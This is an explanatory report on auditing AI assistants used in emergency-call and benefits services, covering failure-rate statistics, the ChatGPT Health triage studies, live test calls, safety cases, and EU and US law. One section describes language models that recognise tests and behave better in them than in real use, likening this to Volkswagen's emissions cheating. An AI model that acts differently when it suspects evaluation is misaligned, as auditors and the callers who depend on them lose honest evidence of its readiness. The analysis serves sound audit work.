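If an assistant's true failure rate is p and cases are independent, the chance that it handles n emergencies of one kind without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common standard is to rule out any p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a center therefore needs about 300 cases without a failure. With one failure it needs about 475 cases in total, and with two about 630.

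A center that handles 130,000 calls a year would get about 13 cases a year of an emergency that occurs once in 10,000 calls, so collecting 300 cases would take 23 years. The center would replace the software many times in that period, and a good record for one version is weak evidence about the next. A year with no failures would still be consistent with an assistant that fails a fifth of these callers, since the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 21%.

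Twenty-three similar centers could collect the cases in one year by pooling their records, if they all ran the same version of the software with similar instructions. They would also have to recognize each emergency afterward, which they could not have done from the log of the blackout call, so a center may have a clean record only because no one checked.

Auditors can easily overlook whether events are independent. Thirteen calls caused by one storm are closer to one trial than to 13. The ventilator failure has no trials to count, so an auditor can only invent many different emergencies and treat each kind as one trial. If a service copes with all 20 kinds it is tested on, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%. That bound assumes the 20 are a fair sample of what could happen, which nobody can check.

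### What simulation and oversampling add

An auditor can simulate 300 calls about oxygen emergencies in an afternoon. This test assumes that the assistant handles simulated calls as it would real ones. Suppose 10% of real callers do something the simulator never produces, such as whispering or handing the phone to a child, and the assistant fails all of them. It could pass every simulated call and still fail one real caller in ten, and more simulated calls would not reveal the problem.

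A center can partly check this assumption on a common emergency. It may have hundreds of recordings of cardiac arrests, so it can test whether the software misses real arrests as often as simulated ones. If the rates match, the simulator becomes more credible for rare emergencies too, although the rates could still differ there.

*Oversampling* means deliberately including more hard cases in a review than their share of the total would give. An auditor who picks 1,000 of the year's 130,000 calls at random has about a one-in-ten chance of including an emergency of the kind above. She can instead search for calls that mention medical equipment, calls from people who rang twice, and calls from addresses that needed an ambulance later that day. She should not use the software's own confidence to choose calls, because Weilnhammer and colleagues found high confidence ratings on every emergency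 that the chatbots in their psychiatric test missed.

Suppose an auditor searches 130,000 calls and finds 2,000 suspicious ones. She reviews 500 of those and 500 of the other 128,000. In the suspicious group she finds 50 missed emergencies, which suggests about 200 in the whole group. In the other group she finds none, but by the rule of three the miss rate there could still be as high as 0.6%, or 768 calls. Most of the misses could therefore be among calls that looked ordinary. Oversampling suspicious calls works only if the search picks out the calls with missed emergencies, and the auditor can't search for a kind of failure she hasn't thought of.

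Test cases built from real records have a similar limit. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes vignettes, or short written cases, based on assessments by Germany's medical on-call service. The vignettes include only people who used the service and only symptoms on its predefined lists, so they leave out anyone who gave up on hold.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

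A dispute in 2026 shows how much a published failure rate can depend on a few cases and on the format of the answers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives consumers medical guidance, on January 7. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies.

The team, based at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. It ran each of the 60 versions in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as cost or transport. In the prompt, the team told ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to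 the emergency room now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

Only 64 of the 960 responses were to vignettes where D was the single right answer. There were four such vignettes, each describing either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up dangerously in the blood. ChatGPT Health answered C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) in 33 of the 64 responses, and 28 of those 33 were about the asthma attack. It often named the warning sign and then explained it away, for example by noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

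The team also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Counting all six situations together would give 33 misses in 192 responses, about 17%, so the headline figure depends heavily on which emergencies are included. Neither percentage estimates how often the product fails real users, and sixteen variants of one asthma attack are not 16 independent trials. The result for the four textbook emergencies is equally weak evidence, because passing on four illnesses is statistically compatible with failing on half of all such illnesses.

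Some of the study's other findings are based on more situations. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation 13.3% of the time when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and 3.3% of the time otherwise. A banner offering the 988 crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one man who had a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results to his message. That is a serious fault in a safeguard, however anyone grades the urgency.

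According to Pulse, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company keeps updating the model. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), a team led from Macquarie University in Sydney, examined the point about typical use in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the 60 vignettes on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only the reference variant of each vignette. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region.

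They first used the original prompt. Then they rewrote each vignette as a patient might phrase it and let the models answer in free text, which two AI judges converted into letters. Finally, they used the same rewrites but required a single-letter answer. The table shows how many responses to the four emergency vignettes fell short of D, with both counts where the judges disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, free text | Six models, rewrite with one letter |
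|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 51.6% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Free text looks three times as dangerous as the original prompt, but much of that difference comes from the scoring. The judges gave every free-text miss a C, typically for advice to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency room if a particular sign appeared. They had to reduce that plan to one letter. Format had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment with the team's own asthma case. Three models chose the emergency letter in at most 6 of 25 attempts, but all three recommended emergency care every time when they could answer freely.

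The Mount Sinai study is good evidence that a live product repeatedly gave doubtful advice about one asthma attack and that its crisis banner was unreliable. It does not show that the product misses half of emergencies. The Macquarie study shows that the rate of missed emergencies can triple when the format changes. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is reliable, since ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies in its own reference answers, and the Macquarie percentages are based on the same four vignettes. The Macquarie study also can't fully separate a change in advice from a change in scoring, because the models wrote new answers for each format.

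The teams also disagree about the right answer. Three Mount Sinai physicians, citing guidelines, rated the asthma attack an emergency, but the physician who checked the Macquarie results did not. Auditors should have several clinicians rate each case before the test, and should report where the ratings differ.

Neither team let the conversation continue, although 37% of the free-text answers included a question for the patient. More conversation can make a chatbot safer or less safe. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India through multi-turn conversations with simulated patients. The chatbots identified emergencies correctly but then backed off. A single-message test can't expose this failure, and users would rate the chatbots higher for it. The developers fixed the problem before they released or expanded the services.

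Results for newer models are somewhat better but still imprecise. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on respiratory questions and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. ChatGPT-5.5's rate was therefore 8%, but the plausible range is about 2% to 19%.

### Testing the whole service

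These studies all tested chatbots, but the husband in the blackout also depends on the queue, the dispatcher and the ambulance. An audit of readiness has to test the chatbot together with all three.

*Unannounced test calls* are the most direct method. Actors or simulated callers ring the public number and describe an emergency, and neither the call-takers nor the software's supplier knows which calls are tests. Three hundred five-minute calls a year take up 25 hours of line time and make up about 0.2% of the center's calls. False emergency calls are generally illegal, so the center has to authorize the tests. One supervisor must know about each test, stop the ambulance before it leaves, and end the call if real callers start to queue.

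Benefits offices can use invented claimants in the same way. In 2014, GAO applied for subsidized health insurance under 12 false identities and obtained it for 11. That audit tested whether ineligible applicants could get coverage. A readiness audit would also include invented claimants who qualify but have lost their payslips in a flood.

Auditors should run *surge tests* in a training room, where no real caller has to wait. Suppose 20 call-takers, each able to handle one request a minute, are receiving 10 simulated requests a minute, and the auditor sends 12 of them home. The remaining eight fall behind by two requests a minute, so after half an hour 60 requests are waiting and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. Under the illustrative costs used earlier, the assistant should by then be sending help itself to a caller with a 3% chance of being in an emergency, and the auditor checks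 whether it does. She should keep raising the load until the fallback fails. Passing at a moderate load can mislead, as it did with Waymo's confirmation checks, which had worked in smaller outages.

Deliberate outages show whether staff can manage without the software. For years Netflix has used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own servers at random, which pushes engineers to build services that survive the loss. A 911 center can't take that risk with callers, but it can switch off its assistant on a quiet morning, with extra staff in the room and a rule for when to switch it back on. Partial failures need testing too, which the auditor can do by blocking the software's alerts in a simulated session and timing how long staff take to notice.

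*Silent running* means that the software processes live calls and records what it would have done, while staff handle the calls without seeing its output. The callers are real, so the results don't depend on a simulator. If the software's decisions differ from the staff's on 3% of calls, the center has 3,900 calls a year, or 75 a week, to review. The center should start with callers whom the staff treated as urgent but the software would have diverted. This method can't show how well the software asks questions, because a human leads the conversation, or how staff would respond to its advice, which largely determined the outcome in Copenhagen. It also misses any emergency that the software and the staff both overlook.

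*Follow-up* covers people whom the service diverted or denied, and services probably skip this part most often, as Seattle's missing outcome measures suggest. Suppose an auditor phones 400 diverted callers the next day and 300 answer, three of whom have come to serious harm. The rate of serious harm among all 400 could be anywhere from 0.75%, if the 100 who didn't answer are all fine, to nearly 26%, if they have all come to serious harm. The auditor therefore has to trace those 100 through hospital and death records, or send someone to visit them at home.

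American food aid already has a version of this follow-up. Federal rules require each state to sample cases in which it denied, suspended or ended benefits and check whether the decision was right. But errors in these cases don't count toward the financial penalties, so a state has much less reason to act on the results.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Common way to get it wrong |
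|---|---|---|
| Time to a human | From first contact until someone with authority takes the case | Leaving out callers who hang up, or reporting only the average |
| Harm while waiting | Deaths, hospital stays, missed meals and evictions before a decision | Starting the clock at the transfer |
| Missed emergencies | Separately for each kind of emergency | Counting variants of one case as many cases |
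| Misses by language and disability | The same test cases in each language, with impaired speech, and by text or relay service | Using too few cases in each group |
| Completed handovers | Cases that a person accepts and acts on | Counting every transfer as a success |
| Fallback results | Cases with no human free in which the caller still got protection | Testing only on quiet days |
| Time to notice a fault | From the start of the fault until staff switch to the backup | Testing only total outages |

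Each group of callers needs its own sample. If the assistant passes all 300 test calls but only 30 are in Spanish, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1% overall and about 10% for Spanish speakers. With simulated callers, a service can afford to run 300 calls in every major language, though fluent speakers have to judge whether the calls sound right.

A test that finds no significant difference between groups doesn't show that a service treats them equally. In the ChatGPT Health study, the under-triage rate was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. The true rate for Black patients could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than the rate for white patients to 14 points higher. The Mount Sinai team acknowledged that this estimate was too imprecise for a firm conclusion about fairness.

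### When a system recognizes a test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. A language model may also behave differently in a test, even if nobody programmed it to. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. The best model scored an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

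An assistant that recognizes test calls can badly distort an audit. Suppose it recognizes 60% of test calls and handles all of those correctly, but misses 10% of emergencies when it doesn't suspect a test. In 300 test calls, the auditor would see about 12 misses, a rate of 4%, while the rate for real callers would be 10%. The assistant could also mistake a real emergency for a test.

The best way to keep the assistant from recognizing a test is to make test calls resemble ordinary ones, with background noise, irrelevant details and callers who interrupt. A multiple-choice question is easy to recognize as a test. Auditors can also compare how the assistant handles the same kind of emergency in test calls and in silent running. If it does much better in the tests, either it recognizes them or they are too easy, and in both cases the test results overstate its readiness. The assistant may mention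 in its written reasoning that it suspects a test, but if it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that it suspected nothing.

Call-takers can learn to expect tests too, as the airline pilots did, so the auditor should ring at irregular times.

### Safety cases, incident reports and outside reviewers

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

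The main claim about the county's assistant might be that it never leaves a person in danger without help on the way. For that to be true, at least four steps have to work: the assistant asks whether anyone is in danger, it understands the answer, it reaches a dispatcher or uses its fallback, and a crew arrives in time. If each step independently works 95% of the time, all four work only 81% of the time. On the night of a storm, each might work 80% of the time, which lowers the total to 41%. A supplier's evidence usually covers only the first two steps, so the county has to write the rest of the argument itself.

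Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that 30 years of successful flying meant the aircraft was safe. A useful safety case therefore lists what would prove it wrong, such as the assistant sending a single test caller to the electricity company, and names someone who must restrict the software if that happens.

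Incident reports reveal problems that no test designer thought of, especially if they include near misses. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. A dispatch center could give call-takers a button for marking calls that nearly went wrong, and give those who use it similar protection from discipline.

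Public databases of AI incidents are a weak substitute for auditing. The OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure*, a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, classes the city's duplicate-call tool as a hazard because nobody has reported harm. That label is fair on the evidence, but the city had not told callers about the AI, so a family would have had little reason to connect a late ambulance with the tool.

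Independent research on these tools is scarce. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies, none of which evaluated machine learning. The ChatGPT Health dispute shows the value of outside review, because the Mount Sinai team released its vignettes and the Macquarie team could rerun them to find out what the headline rate depended on. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says the team will keep testing updated versions. Published cases can end up in training data, though, so auditors should hold some back.

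An outside reviewer also needs access to call recordings and outcomes, the freedom to choose the test cases, and the right to publish without approval from the supplier or the county. A reviewer whom the supplier pays and can replace has an obvious incentive to be lenient.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists two high-risk uses that apply directly to these services. One is AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The other is AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services, or sets their priorities.

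The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of high-risk systems. One is software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even if a caseworker makes the decision, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. Another is software that listens to a live call and prompts the call-taker, which describes the Copenhagen and Seattle systems well. A third is a chatbot that judges urgency for an emergency mental health service. A general chatbot probably isn't high-risk, since the category depends on the provider's intended use.

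Software that only transcribes emergency calls falls outside the category. This is a weakness, because one wrongly transcribed word can change the response as much as a wrong classification. An assistant on a non-emergency line may also fall outside it, because its supplier could say it was never intended for emergency calls.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, test it against measures set in advance, use suitable data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. It mentions automation bias and backup plans. Public bodies that use such a system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. But for systems used for benefits and emergency calls, the provider normally checks its own compliance, and no outside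 body has to test the system.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, including those that an AI system causes indirectly. Providers usually have 15 days to report, or 10 after a death. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) offered a draft reporting template. But providers can only report harm they hear about, and that again depends on somebody following up with diverted callers.

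Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the core requirements for benefits and emergency-call systems to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards that providers can use to show compliance, the one on quality management.

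Under the transition rules, a system already in service before December 2, 2027 must meet the main requirements only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A dispatch center that installs triage software in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before those requirements apply. European cities buying such software now would do well to write the requirements into the contract.

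### What American rules require

The United States has no general federal requirement that a county audit the AI on its emergency line. The closest federal rules bind only federal agencies, so they cover the Social Security Administration but not a state benefits office or a county 911 center. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. The category includes safety-critical functions of emergency services and many decisions about federal benefits. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train the people who oversee them, and offer a way to appeal. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Agencies can waive these safeguards in some circumstances.

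Older rules cover parts of the service around the AI. The Federal Communications Commission requires the companies that deliver 911 calls to certify the reliability of their networks every year, including backup power, and to alert affected centers within 30 minutes of discovering an outage. Those rules don't require anyone to test whether an assistant understands the calls that get through. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires 911 centers to give direct access to people who use text telephones, but it doesn't require them to measure how often software misses disabled callers' emergencies.

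State rules mostly concern disclosure and impact assessments. Since 2025, California state agencies that communicate with people about services and benefits using generative AI must disclose this and explain how to reach a human employee. That would help a claimant who receives a confusing letter, as long as an employee answers. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires government agencies, including local ones, to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system. Since February 2024, Connecticut state agencies have had to complete an impact assessment before introducing AI. The state also requires ongoing checks for unlawful discrimination.

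None of these three laws requires a surge test, a deliberate outage or a phone call to the people a service diverted. A county can get most of that through its purchasing contract, which can require silent running before launch, unannounced test calls afterward, access to logs, notice of every model update, and the right to publish the results. The county has the most bargaining power before it signs, because a center that has already cut its staff can't easily switch the software off.
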